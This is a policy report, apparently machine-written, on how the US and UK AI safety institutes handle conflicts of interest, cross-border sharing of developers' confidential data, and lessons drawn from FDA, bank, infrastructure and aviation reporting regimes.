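Critics call this traffic a "revolving door", a phrase that covers several problems with different remedies:

- *Favoritism.* A tester goes easy on a company that used to employ her, in which she owns shares, or that she hopes to join.
- *Leakage.* She takes what one company showed the institute to a competitor. This doesn't require dishonesty, since she can't unlearn a good idea.
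- *Lost knowledge.* She leaves, and none of her colleagues know that the institute had promised to keep a certain file away from other agencies.

If a tester stays out of all work involving her former employer, she cannot favor it, but the institute loses the help of the person who best understands that company's models.

### Who has moved

Elizabeth Kelly, the US institute's first director, oversaw its 2024 agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. She left in February 2025 after about a year (Insurance Journal, 2025) and is now Head of Beneficial Deployments at Anthropic (Concordia, *Elizabeth Kelly*). No published account suggests that she has misused anything she learned in government.

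Paul Christiano has moved in both directions. From 2017 to 2021 he led research at OpenAI on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend). In April 2024 he became the US institute's head of AI safety, hired to design and run tests of the most advanced models (U.S. Department of Commerce, *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*). On 9 September 2026, Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* reported his return to OpenAI as a board director.

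He joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, and became a non-voting observer on the company's own board. He also sits on the committee that oversees safety and security across OpenAI. Axios described his government job in the past tense. But the OpenAI Foundation called him a current senior adviser at the institute and said he would recuse himself from all matters related to OpenAI and all model evaluations, which would be unnecessary if he had already left the government.

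One critic commenting on Christiano's *personal statement on joining the openai nonprofit board* argued that ties to OpenAI had made safety researchers, including the critic, behave with less integrity. The complaint was about how honestly researchers discuss AI companies, not about government data.

The UK institute has also recruited from developers. Geoffrey Irving left Google DeepMind in December 2023, joined the institute in April 2024 as a research director, and later became its chief scientist. In *Reflections on AISI* he announced that he was leaving, for family reasons, to start an alignment research nonprofit. He will continue to advise the institute. Brigit Goebelbecker, who worked on the institute's strategy, became chief executive of the Cooperative AI Foundation, another nonprofit, in October 2026, according to the foundation's *CAIF Appoints First CEO*.

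There is less public evidence of British testers joining AI companies. That may be because few have done so, or because the government publishes little about the later jobs of officials below the senior grades.

### Four days in April

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, formerly a researcher at OpenAI and then Anthropic, to run the US institute. He started on Monday, 20 April, and the White House pushed him out that Thursday, according to a Washington Post report summarized in Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026). The Post's anonymous sources said officials were concerned that he had worked at Anthropic, which was fighting the administration over military use of its models. One source said some senior White House figures had not heard about his selection in advance.

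The Commerce Department gave a milder account. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reported that a spokesman thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to go in another direction. In this account, Burns was still completing the hiring process. An earlier version of the article said he would leave the institute, which fits the Post's account better. Straight Arrow's *Third AI leader out in a year* also attributed his removal to his Anthropic ties. None of these reports mentions a breach of ethics rules or any misuse of data.

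Dean Ball, a former Trump administration AI adviser, wrote that Burns had given up valuable Anthropic stock and moved across the country for the job. Ball called Burns's removal a "dumb but predictable own goal". Two months later, Ball announced that he was joining OpenAI, according to Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026).

Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term, replaced Burns. He resigned in July after about three months, with no reason given at the time (Collins, 2026, *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned*). NIST director Arvind Raman became acting head, according to a Commerce spokesperson (Mitchell, 2026, *SCOOP*). ABC News reported that Raman was still doing both jobs in early November.

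This turnover matters more at an institute whose agreements are unpublished and may be vague. If Kelly or Fall promised a developer in a meeting that only two people would read a document, the developer's notes may now be the only record of that promise.

### What American law restricts

The main conflict-of-interest statute, 18 U.S.C. § 208, makes it a crime for federal officials to take a substantial part in a specific matter that affects their own finances. The ban also covers matters that affect the finances of a spouse, a minor child, any organization they serve as a director or employee, or any employer with which they are negotiating a job. The maximum sentence is one year in prison, or five years if the violation is willful.

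An official with shares in a developer has to sell them, stay out of matters that affect the company, or get a waiver. If the official sells, the government can let them postpone the tax on any profit. A separate exemption covers small holdings in publicly traded companies, but not shares in private start-ups.

Section 208 explains much of Christiano's recusal. The Foundation he helps direct owns a large stake in OpenAI, so a test of an OpenAI model could affect the Foundation's finances. His promise to stay out of all evaluations is also sensible, because a bad result for Anthropic might help OpenAI win customers. But evaluating models was his specialty, so the institute loses a good deal of expertise. Recusal also doesn't address what he already knows from more than two years of working on evaluations of advanced models, and he now helps oversee safety at a company that makes them.

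Section 208 stops applying to a past employer once an official has no financial ties to it. An ethics regulation partly fills this gap. For a year after leaving a company, officials should normally avoid matters in which it is a party if a reasonable person would doubt their impartiality, unless their agency authorizes them to take part. Burns had most recently worked at Anthropic, so if the administration was worried about favoritism, it could have had somebody else supervise tests of Anthropic's models during his first year. The regulation does not cover old friendships once the year is over, or a tester's hope of a job that nobody has yet discussed.

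Another statute, 18 U.S.C. § 207, applies after officials leave. They may never contact the government on someone else's behalf to influence a specific matter, such as a contract or an investigation, that involved a particular company and that they personally worked on. The most highly paid officials must also wait a year before lobbying their old agency about anything.

Section 207 lets a tester start at a developer the day after leaving government, and generally allows the tester to advise the new employer behind the scenes. For example, Kelly presumably could not try to persuade NIST on Anthropic's behalf to change the 2024 agreement, but she could explain to Anthropic's negotiators how NIST thinks. The law also exempts purely scientific or technical communications made under a procedure the agency has approved, which is useful when a former tester explains a new employer's model to the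 institute.

### What British rules restrict

British civil servants must declare any shares they could use their official position to profit from, and follow their department's instructions on whether to keep or sell them. They also must not take part in decisions that could affect the value of their investments. These duties come from the terms of their employment, and breaking them is not in itself a crime.

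The British business appointment rules govern the jobs that officials take for up to two years after leaving. Senior officials must seek permission before accepting outside work. More junior ones, probably including most testers, need it only in certain circumstances, such as when they have had access to commercially sensitive information about their new employer's competitors. That provision makes the rules better suited to preventing leaks than section 207. The department can impose a waiting period, forbid lobbying, or keep the person away from certain work.

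Rishi Sunak went through a similar process for former ministers. He had announced the institute as prime minister in 2023, and in October 2025 he became an adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft. The committee responsible at the time told him not to use privileged information, and not to lobby the government for the companies during his first two years out of office. It could only advise him and could not punish a breach. The government abolished the committee that October and gave its work to other watchdogs.

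For officials, the rules have more force because they are part of the employment contract. But to enforce them, the department would have to take a former employee to court, and English judges enforce restrictions on future work only if they are reasonable. The developer whose secrets are at stake has no formal role in the decision and may not know that the tester has applied.

### A tester leaves for a competitor

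Suppose a tester at the US institute reads a developer's confidential training method. Six months later, one of that developer's competitors offers her a job on the team that trains its models.

Suppose an institute employee has read one developer's confidential method and then starts negotiating a job with a competitor. Section 208 bars her from working on tests that affect the competitor, but she has already read the method. Section 207 restricts former employees' contact with the government, so it is almost irrelevant to her new job, where she will be talking to engineers. The Trade Secrets Act may not bind her once she has resigned.

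The developer has a better remedy under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, which allows it to sue her and the competitor if they use the method. If she steals the secret, she could also face up to ten years in federal prison. But a court cannot use the Act to keep her out of a job merely because of what she knows. In California, where many developers are based, employers also generally cannot enforce agreements not to work for a competitor.

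It would be very difficult to prove that a former institute employee had used one developer's confidential information at a competitor, because she would not have to copy a file. At the institute, she may have read a document describing an approach that the developer tried and dropped. If a colleague at the competitor suggests the same approach in a planning meeting, she might say she doubts it will work, which could save the company a few million dollars. She may not remember where her doubt came from, and the institute's audit trail would show only that she had read the document as part of her job.

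If a staff member left the UK institute for an AI company, officials could make her wait before starting or bar her from working on model training. She would still owe a duty of confidence in the new job, but the law treats secrets differently from professional skill. In 1986 the Court of Appeal refused to stop Colin Fowler, a chicken company's former sales manager, from using his knowledge of its customers and prices in a rival business. The court held that a former employee must protect trade secrets, but not everything the employer considered confidential. A complete training recipe would probably count as a trade secret, but a hunch that a certain method fails might not.

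### Budgets, staff and pay

The UK institute has about eight times the US institute's budget, which lets it hire far more people.

| | US institute | UK institute |
|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | $10 million | £66 million |
| Staff | Perhaps 40 at most (estimate) | Hundreds, more than 100 of them technical |
| Technical pay | Up to just under $200,000 on ordinary federal scales | About £65,000 to £145,000 in 2025 advertisements |

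The American staff figure assumes each employee costs $250,000, including benefits and overheads, and that nothing is spent on computing, so the real number could be lower. The institute can also borrow people from elsewhere in NIST. The British institute grew from dozens of staff to hundreds in about two years, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation.

Developers' advertisements for researchers often list base salaries above $300,000, and the shares that come with the job can be worth much more. A tester who moves to a developer could easily double her income. A small institute also has fewer ways to limit what each tester sees. The UK institute could assign separate teams to OpenAI and Anthropic, so that a person leaving for one would know little about the other. The US institute probably has too few specialists to do this.

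ABC News reported that OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the US institute more money and support. This may be good advice, but it is awkward for testers to depend on the companies they test to argue for their budget.

### Would longer cooling-off periods help?

A cooling-off period bars a former official from certain jobs for a time. It could reduce leakage because training methods go out of date. If the developer's algorithms keep improving at the pace in the invented packet, after six months the method the tester read will need about 1.9 times as much computing power as the newest one, and after a year it will need 3.5 times as much.

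How long she should wait depends on how far behind the competitor is. A company one year behind would gain little from hearing about the method a year late, because its own methods should have become about as efficient by then. A company two years behind would still save a year of work. A two-year wait would be safer in both cases, but she would miss so much research that developers might no longer want to hire her.

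An unpaid wait would make hiring much harder. The institute would be asking a researcher to accept half the pay, sell her shares, and then spend a year without a salary before returning to her old career. Many good candidates would refuse, and the testers the institute did hire would be less likely to notice a dangerous ability. Burns's removal has probably discouraged some candidates already, since he gave up his shares and lost the job within a week.

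Financial trading firms handle such conflicts with "garden leave", which means paying departing staff to wait before they start a new job. Six months of garden leave for a British tester earning £105,000 would cost £52,500, so ten departures a year would take less than 1% of the institute's budget. In the United States, five departures a year at $90,000 each would take 4.5% of the institute's budget, and Congress would probably have to authorize the payments.

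People also take these jobs for reasons other than money. Irving expected to give up technical safety research when he left DeepMind, because he thought most of the useful work needed a developer's access to models and computing power. He later called that "a bad take" and described the institute as his favorite job so far. Someone with similar motives might accept six months of paid leave at the end of the job, particularly if the restriction covered only the teams that train competing models and still allowed work at a university or nonprofit.

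The waiting period should apply only to people who have read the most valuable secrets, such as training methods. Applying it to every tester would be excessive, because someone who had only sent prompts to an unreleased model would know little that a competitor could use after the launch. Before each tester leaves, the institute could also record which files that person has read and what the institute has promised developers about those files. The institute could use this record to decide who needs to wait, and a new director could check the previous director's agreements without asking a developer such as OpenAI.

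## Can allied governments' institutes share what they hold?

Allied institutes share their testing methods freely and sometimes share results, but they usually need a developer's permission to pass on its secrets. Agreements between governments do not override the developer's contracts. Even that permission may not be enough, because the developer's government may object, as the White House did in September 2026.

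### What the institutes have agreed to share

The US and UK institutes became partners before OpenAI or Anthropic signed agreements with the US institute. US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo and Michelle Donelan, then Britain's technology secretary, signed a memorandum of understanding on 1 April 2024, according to UK Parliament's *UK-US Partnership on AI safety research* (2024). In the UK government's summary of the memorandum, *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024), the institutes intended to develop a common approach to evaluating models, work together on technical research, jointly test at least one publicly available model, and consider exchanging staff. They would also share information about all their activities "in accordance with national laws and regulations, and contracts".

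The last word matters most to developers. If NIST has promised Anthropic not to show a document to anyone else, the memorandum does not allow NIST to send it to the UK institute.

The institutes are not free to share everything they hold. An institute owns its *methods*, such as test questions and scoring software, and can give them to anyone. It also produces its own *test results*, though a transcript may reveal how a developer's safeguards work. Only the developer can grant *model access*, unless the institute has a copy of the weights. *Company secrets*, such as a training method, still belong to the developer after an institute has read them.

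The two institutes clearly share methods and results. The UK's AI Security Institute passed on its findings about Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, and the two jointly tested Kimi K3 in July 2026. It is less clear whether they share access to models. The UK institute says on its blog that the 2024 agreement was partly to "share model access", but the government's summary does not mention this. Both institutes have tested unreleased models from OpenAI and Anthropic, but each had its own relationship with the companies, and no public account describes one institute giving the other its access.

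Institutes also work together through an international network, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024 and met in Seoul in July 2026. Its members included Britain, the United States, the EU, Japan, Canada and Singapore. It was first called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It deals mainly with methods, and according to NIST it has published a list of key practices and open questions about measuring AI. In their first joint exercise, members tested Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights Meta had already published, so no member had to share confidential data.

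Britain has added agreements with individual countries. One with Australia, announced in May 2026, covers good practice in evaluation and the sharing of research findings.

Anthropic's agreement with Japan's institute, signed on 29 October 2025, is also modest. According to Japan AISI's *米Anthropic社とMOCを締結しました* (2025), the two will exchange information and best practices on how companies can evaluate their models' capabilities, limitations and risks. They will also discuss trends in AI and support work on internationally applicable tools and benchmarks. The Japanese summary does not mention unreleased models or confidential data, whereas access to Anthropic's major new models was central to NIST's 2024 announcement. Japan's institute therefore has fewer of Anthropic's secrets to leak, but no stated expectation of seeing a dangerous model before its public release.

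| Arrangement | Methods | Test results | Model access | Company secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US and UK institutes, 2024 | Yes | Yes | Unclear, apart from a public model | Only where laws and contracts allow |
| International network | Yes | Yes, from joint exercises | Public model in the first exercise | Not reported |
| UK and Australian institutes, 2026 | Yes | Research findings | Not reported | Not reported |
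| Anthropic and Japan's institute, 2025 | Yes | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |

### Who has to agree before a secret travels

Governments usually share intelligence under *originator control*, meaning whoever supplied the information decides who else may see it. If the United States gives Britain a report, Britain may not show it to France without American permission. American agencies can mark a document "ORCON" to require their permission for further sharing, or "NOFORN" to bar sharing it with foreigners.

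Originator control depends heavily on trust, and a court can override it. In 2010 the English Court of Appeal ordered the government to publish seven paragraphs about American intelligence on the treatment of Binyam Mohamed, a British resident who had been held at Guantánamo Bay. Ministers had argued that publication would make the United States less willing to share. The judges took this seriously, but an American court had already made similar findings public. (Parliament changed the law in 2013 to make such orders harder to obtain.)

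Formal security agreements make originator control more dependable. Britain and the United States have had one since 1961. Each promises to protect the other's classified information much as it protects its own, and not to pass it on without consent. In 2007 the United States signed an agreement with the EU and another with Japan covering military information.

Agreements between governments to share classified information would not normally cover a developer's training method, because it is a company secret that no government has classified. If American officials did classify it, the US agreement with Britain would apply, but a US agency would control further sharing and might not consult the developer.

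A written waiver from the developer is the simplest form of permission to share unclassified data. Companies seeking merger approval in both the United States and the European Union often sign waivers so that the authorities can compare confidential documents. An AI developer's waiver could name the file, the recipient, the purpose and a deletion date. If the data's owner consents, NIST's staff should also face little risk under the Trade Secrets Act.

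Article 78 of the EU's AI Act lets the Commission exchange confidential information with "regulatory authorities" outside the EU that have a confidentiality arrangement with it. Neither the US institute nor the UK one is a regulator, so it is doubtful that either could receive a developer's file this way.

### How an ally's laws can expose the data

If the US and UK institutes hold the same file, a competitor can send its freedom of information request to whichever has weaker grounds for refusing.

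British law has an exemption for confidential information from a foreign state, but officials must still consider whether the public interest favors release. If the requester appeals, a tribunal can disagree with the officials. NIST could object to release but could not veto it. The exemption for breach of confidence is stronger and would probably also cover a developer's secrets that had come through NIST. The European Commission generally consults outside parties before releasing their documents, but a foreign government can block release only if the document has a high enough security classification.

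Sharing test results can sometimes protect them better from disclosure. Both countries' exemptions for company secrets give weak protection to results that an institute produces itself. If the UK institute sends its results to NIST, however, NIST has obtained them from someone else. American courts have treated foreign government agencies as "persons" under Exemption 4, so NIST could argue that its copy is exempt if it contains confidential commercial information, though the UK institute's copy would gain no protection.

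A partner country's legislature can also ask for the data. The US Freedom of Information Act gives NIST no right to withhold it from a congressional committee, even if the UK institute supplied it on the understanding that only testers would read it.

### When sharing counts as an export

Emailing a file to another country can be an export. American rules control "technology", meaning information needed to develop, produce or use a controlled item. Telling a foreign national about such technology inside the United States also counts as an export, so the rules could apply to what a British tester is told in Washington during the kind of staff exchange that the 2024 memorandum suggested. The rules can also still apply to American technology once it is abroad, so the British institute might need a license to forward a file to the Japanese one. Exceptions cover some transfers to friendly governments.

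In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that required licenses to export the weights of the most powerful unpublished models. That May, the Trump administration announced it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. But the Commerce Department can still act against particular models, as it did in June 2026 when it made Anthropic suspend two.

A detailed description of a training method might count as controlled technology, depending on what it helps someone make. The acceleration table in the invented packet almost certainly would not, because its three numbers are not enough to build a model.

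### The acceleration table goes abroad

Suppose the developer in the invented packet is American and sends the US institute its table of three figures: AI writes 90% of its research code, algorithmic gains come at 1.8 times the earlier pace, and 35% of its computing power goes to automated research. The institute's staff want their allies' opinion.

| Transfer | Permission needed | Main obstacle |
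|---|---|---|
| Developer to US institute | The developer's | It can refuse |
| US institute to UK institute | The developer's, or some other authority that satisfies the Trade Secrets Act | The White House may object |
| UK institute to EU AI Office | The developer's and NIST's | The Office could use the figures in a case against the developer |
| UK institute to Japan's institute | The developer's and NIST's | No published agreement covers company secrets |

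Whether NIST can send the table to London depends largely on the agreement under which the developer provided it. Under a CRADA, NIST needs the developer's consent. If the agreement is a vague MOU, NIST's lawyers might decide that some general law on international cooperation lets them send it.

The English duty of confidence should bind British officials even though they signed no agreement with the developer, and they should be allowed to use the table only for the purpose NIST sent it for. But the British institute is now part of the Cabinet Office, and it would be hard to prove that a minister's new policy on computing power had nothing to do with the 35% figure.

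A developer would be least likely to let the EU AI Office have the table. The Office must explain why it needs such figures when it requests them, and a copy from the UK would get around that requirement. Because the Office can ask the developer directly, a tip about what to ask for might be more useful to it than the table itself. A British official who informally suggested that the Office ask about computing power would probably breach confidence, even without sharing a file.

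By the time the table reached Tokyo, it would have been shared three times, and the developer might have a contract with only one of the three institutes holding it. To get every copy deleted, the developer might have to rely on NIST to pass the request to London, and on London to pass it to Tokyo. The developer would do better to send the table separately to each institute it trusts, under written terms that forbid sharing it further.

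### Britain and Claude Mythos 5.1

Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, the model it did not submit to the UK institute, on 1 September 2026. The model had relaxed safeguards and was available only to approved partners, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. Anthropic designed it for cybersecurity and the life sciences. Jones reported that Anthropic vetted users through two programs, one of which it had developed with the US government.

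Anthropic announced that only certain American organizations could have the model for now. It said it was coordinating with the US government to include more partners at home and abroad "as quickly as possible". It did not explain why a government safety institute had to wait with the others.

Anthropic had said much the same about Mythos 5 in June, after the government let some American organizations use it again (*Redeploying Fable 5*). The UK institute was running Mythos 5 in its hacking tests by late July. So foreign organizations had already had to wait for a Mythos model.

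British officials feared a "wider protectionist shift" among American technology companies, according to a Financial Times report that ITPro summarized. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) described fears in Britain that Washington alone would review the most advanced models. Publicly, however, the Cabinet Office said that the institute still worked closely with Anthropic and had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release a week earlier.

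Anthropic did not seem to want to cut Britain off. On the day these reports appeared, its head of public-sector business, Teresa Carlson, told a cybersecurity conference that it wanted "our five eye community" to have its tools, according to FedScoop (2026). The Five Eyes are an intelligence-sharing alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. However, selling tools to allies is different from letting them test a model first.

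The American explanation came on 24 September, when Politico reported that the White House had asked for US testers to go first. According to Stan, a senior official called this "our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". If so, either American testers finished with Astra before the British saw it, or OpenAI did not follow the policy. Politico treated the Mythos 5.1 decision as a sign that Anthropic had agreed to the request. Anthropic declined to comment.

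The request also affected less specialized models. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, the same day that OpenAI released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Kelly counted these among the models that the institute would not get to test early. The institute could presumably still use the public versions like any customer, but too late to get a flaw fixed before launch.

The White House dropped its objection in October. *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) reports that Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, had lobbied for the change. He said he was "very confident" that Britain could test the latest models, but added that a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

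UK AISI again drew on pre-deployment tests in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, published on 2 December 2026. It had tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, the successor to the model it had missed. Neither government has announced a rule that would prevent a similar request.

### More testers and more places to leak

When several institutes examine the same model, they can draw on each other's resources and check each other's findings. The UK institute has far more staff than the American one, while the American institute can call on nuclear laboratories and the NSA. In 2024 the UK institute shared a jailbreak with the American testers, so they did not have to invent their own. If American officials softened a finding to please a company or the White House, independent British results could reveal that.

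Each additional holder also adds risk. Suppose, for illustration, that each institute has an independent 2% chance of leaking a file in a given year. The chance of at least one leak that year is about 8% with four holders and 18% with ten. The real figure surely varies a good deal between institutes, and a spy would choose the weakest. A leak would also be harder to trace, because it could have come from any of the holders.

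The case for sharing is strongest for methods, which can be shared without any company's secrets, and for security flaws that the developer has agreed to let other testers see. It is weaker for data on how fast an American company is speeding up. The British do not need the 35% figure to test a model, but their government would learn something about its own prospects from it, and might use it in trade talks or to justify spending on its own computing power. American officials who expect this have a reason to keep the data in Washington, even if the developer is willing to share it.

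NIST could warn its allies that at least one developer had passed an agreed threshold, without naming the developer or sharing the table. There are so few leading developers, though, that the allies could probably guess which one it was.

A developer that sends its figures directly to each institute could also report different ones, such as gains of 1.8 to Washington and 1.3 to Brussels. The institutes could check for this without exchanging tables by comparing the two files' fingerprints, which match only if the tables do. But an outsider who obtained a fingerprint could recover the three figures by trying every possible table. With 100 possible values for each of the two percentages and 41 for the pace of gains (1.0 to 5.0 in steps of 0.1), there are only 410,000 tables, which a laptop could test in seconds. To prevent this, the developer would have to put the same long, secret random number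 in every copy before sending it.

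## What do other regulators' records show about keeping company secrets?

American agencies have long held company secrets. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and US bank supervisors can require companies to hand over data, while two smaller programs, one for infrastructure and one for aviation, rely on voluntary submissions. The infrastructure program puts the strictest limits on what officials may do with the data, but it received very little at first. The aviation program has the best record of protecting secrets, mostly because it doesn't keep names. An AI institute could copy many of these arrangements, but removing names would do little to hide a company that has only four or five rivals.

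### Drug applications

A company cannot sell a new drug in the United States until the FDA approves it, and the FDA must first see the trial results, the drug's composition and how it is made. The agency can use this data to reject the drug, but it has less freedom to use it for the benefit of competitors. When a drug contains a new active ingredient, the FDA generally has to wait five years before accepting a generic manufacturer's application that relies on the original company's trials.

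An FDA rule, available on FindLaw, names two laws that protect company secrets, the Trade Secrets Act and section 301(j) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. Section 301(j) covers only secret methods and processes, but it forbids both revealing them and using them for personal advantage. It applies to "any person", so it can cover a scientist who has left the agency. A first offense can bring a year in prison. Under a similar law for AI, a tester who read one developer's training method and then used it at a competitor would commit a crime.

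Access inside the FDA depends on a person's job. Besides the reviewers, the agency may show an application's summary to its advisory committees and to officials whose duties require them to understand it, according to the regulations on CustomsMobile. That did not stop Cheng Yi Liang, an FDA chemist who looked up pending decisions in an internal database and traded on them, making more than $3.7 million. A judge sentenced him to five years in prison in 2012. Prosecutors relied on securities law, and section 301(j) would probably not have helped them, since an approval decision is not a manufacturing method. (Neither is a table of acceleration figures.)

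Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2001), the FDA releases none of the data in an application before approval, even if the company has announced that it applied. The exception is that the commissioner may publish a summary of safety and effectiveness data for discussion of a particular issue. After approval, the FDA publishes its reviewers' assessments but not trade secrets or confidential commercial information. The second category is broad: the Code of Federal Regulations (2013) defined it as valuable business data of a type that companies customarily hold "in strict confidence".

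For decades the FDA also treated its rejection letters as confidential, which let companies choose how to describe them. In a 2015 *BMJ* study, Peter Lurie and colleagues at the agency compared 61 of the letters with the companies' press releases. The press releases covered only 14% of the statements in the letters. Seven letters reported a higher death rate among patients who took the drug, and only one of the press releases mentioned it. In 2025 the FDA began publishing the letters with trade secrets redacted, so it could presumably have warned people about the deaths much earlier without revealing those secrets.

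### Bank examinations

Bank examiners can inspect almost any record a bank has, and much of what they keep secret is their own work. The best-known example is the CAMELS rating, which scores a bank from 1 (best) to 5 on its capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. Banks may not disclose their ratings except in very limited circumstances, according to Community Banking Connections' *Confidential Supervisory Information Disclosure Rules*.

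Exemption 8 of US FOIA covers records related to examinations of financial institutions. The Federal Reserve's rules build on it and define *confidential supervisory information* to include whatever the Fed creates or obtains through supervision and anything derived from it, according to eCFR. An AI institute with an exemption like this would not have to argue about whether it had "obtained" a jailbreak from a developer or written the jailbreak itself. The Fed can release many other exempt records if it thinks that would serve the public interest, but supervisory information has a separate procedure.

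The information also belongs to the Fed, even when the bank holds it. Arnold & Porter (2019) described a proposal to restate this rule and make it easier for banks to share the information with their affiliates, auditors and outside lawyers, and for the Fed to share it with other banking agencies. The Federal Reserve Board's *Rules Regarding Availability of Information* (2020) completed the revision. Under another federal law, a bank does not lose legal privilege over a document by giving it to its supervisor. A similar rule would be worth adopting for AI, because a developer's lawyers may otherwise advise against sharing a frank memo about a safety failure.

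Regulators may use the data against the bank, since the purpose of examining banks is to correct them. The penalties for disclosure can be heavy, at least for banks. FindKnowDo's *Fed Orders Firm to Pay $36.3 Million Penalty for Unauthorized Use* describes the 2016 penalty against Goldman Sachs, whose staff had put confidential supervisory information into presentations to win clients. In 2015, a former New York Fed examiner who had joined Goldman pleaded guilty to stealing government property, as did the Fed employee who had passed him documents. Neither went to prison. Fornaris's *Civil Money Penalties Imposed on Bank for Unauthorized Disclosure* reports fines totaling about $32.4 million on a foreign bank in January 2024.

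### What the secrecy hid at Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank failed on 10 March 2023, a day after customers withdrew $42 billion. The Federal Reserve's review, published that April, revealed that the bank had 31 open supervisory warnings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. Examiners had also lowered its rating the previous summer. Most of the bank's deposits exceeded the federal insurance limit, so its customers had a strong interest in knowing about the warnings and the downgrade, but the law barred the bank from telling them.

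Secrecy was only partly to blame. The bank's published accounts showed that it had lost about $15 billion on bonds it was holding to maturity, almost as much as its equity, and for months few people paid attention. Outsiders could not see that examiners were worried and that management had been slow to respond. If they had known, some would have pressed the bank to act and others would have withdrawn their money.

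Defenders of secrecy usually point to that second group. A supervisor who publishes a bad rating may cause the run it was meant to help prevent. Bankers might also tell examiners less if their remarks could be published. Both arguments are reasonable, but they justify delaying publication better than permanent secrecy. Since 2010, the Fed has had to name the banks that borrow from the discount window, its emergency lending facility, about two years after each loan. It also publishes large banks' stress-test results by name, and those haven't caused runs.

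A run on an AI developer is harder to picture because customers keep no savings there, though investors could sell and a rival government could speed up its own program. The main similarity is that officials can know for months that a company isn't fixing a problem while the people at risk hear nothing about it.

### Infrastructure owners' weaknesses

Congress passed the Critical Infrastructure Information Act in 2002 to persuade owners of power grids, pipelines and similar systems to tell the government where those systems were vulnerable. Such material is known as Protected Critical Infrastructure Information (PCII). The cybersecurity agency CISA runs the resulting program under detailed rules, set out in eCFR's *Protected Critical Infrastructure Information*.

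A company sends its information voluntarily, with a statement that it expects protection, which starts on receipt. Within 30 days, the program office acknowledges the submission and gives it a tracking number. A database records who receives the information and when officials destroy it. If the office decides that the material doesn't qualify, the company can ask to have it returned or destroyed. Officials must tell the company about a leak unless doing so could hamper an investigation or harm security.

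The program's limits on use set it apart. Federal, state and local officials may use the information to protect infrastructure, but not for any "collateral regulatory purpose" unless both the program manager and the company agree in writing. The statute, reproduced by CustomsMobile, also bars anyone from using the information directly in a civil lawsuit without the company's consent. If a water company reports that an intruder could reach its chlorine tanks, a workplace-safety inspector may not fine the company based on that report, but could still visit the site, notice the same tanks and fine it.

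Congress and its auditors can see the information, and investigators can use it in criminal cases, but whoever makes such a disclosure must notify the program manager in writing at the same time. Contractors' employees have to sign nondisclosure agreements. A federal official who leaks the information loses the job and can get up to a year in prison, a fine of up to $250,000, or both, according to DHS's *Penalties for Violations of the Protected Critical Infrastructure Information (PCII) Program*. The material is exempt from US FOIA requests. The public gets only warnings, which officials write to hide whose weakness prompted them.

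On paper, this is nearly everything an AI developer could want, but few companies used the program in its early years. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Information Sharing* (2006) that the program had received about 290 submissions by January 2006, almost two years after it opened. The department had not worked out what information it needed or how it would use it, and it had issued no warnings based on the information it had received. Owners did not trust the government to use or protect their data. The department then published final rules, explained its needs on a website and let other agencies accept submissions, and GAO closed its recommendations as implemented. Fifteen years later, the Congressional Research Service noted in *Critical Infrastructure Policy* that owners still did not necessarily use such programs just because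 they existed.

AI developers might already be able to use PCII for some secrets. The definition covers information about the security of critical infrastructure, including cyberattacks, so a prompt that gets a model to break into a power company's network might qualify. The program manager can also authorize employees of other agencies, possibly including NIST, to receive submissions. Acceleration data fits the definition badly, because a figure for how quickly a company's algorithms are improving doesn't show whether an attacker could shut down a power station.

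PCII status also restricts what recipients may do with information without changing the original owner's other duties. Santa Clara County in California tried to withhold detailed map data from the public, citing the data's PCII status. An appeals court rejected that argument because the county had submitted the data to the federal government rather than received it, according to RCFP's *California court orders release of county map data*.

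### Pilots who report to NASA

In December 1974, an airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people aboard. Another airline's crew had nearly hit the same mountain a few weeks earlier and told their own company, but the warning never reached the pilots who crashed. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a voluntary reporting program in April 1975. But the FAA can suspend a pilot's license, and it concluded that people would report more if another agency collected the reports. NASA, which has no power over pilots, has collected them since 1975 under an agreement between the two agencies.

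The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describes how pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers report to NASA what went wrong. The form has a strip with the person's name and contact details. NASA staff may call to clarify something, then they stamp the strip with the date, send it back and keep no copy of it. They also remove anything else in the report that could identify the people involved. NASA (2017) says it removes the identities of companies too.

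The FAA promises not to ask NASA for the original safety reports, and a federal regulation (14 CFR 91.25) forbids the FAA to use them for enforcement, except when they concern crimes or accidents. NASA warns people not to send reports of crimes or accidents, and it passes them on with the names attached. The FAA's circular sets no special penalty for a leak. According to the FAA, confidentiality had not been breached under NASA's management as of 2021. The FAA has an interest in saying so, but the claim is plausible because an intruder would find very few names in NASA's records.

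Pilots who break a rule by accident and report it within ten days avoid a fine or suspension, provided that they have had no violation in the previous five years and the incident did not show that they were unfit to fly. The FAA can still record the violation. The stamped strip proves that the pilot reported in time.

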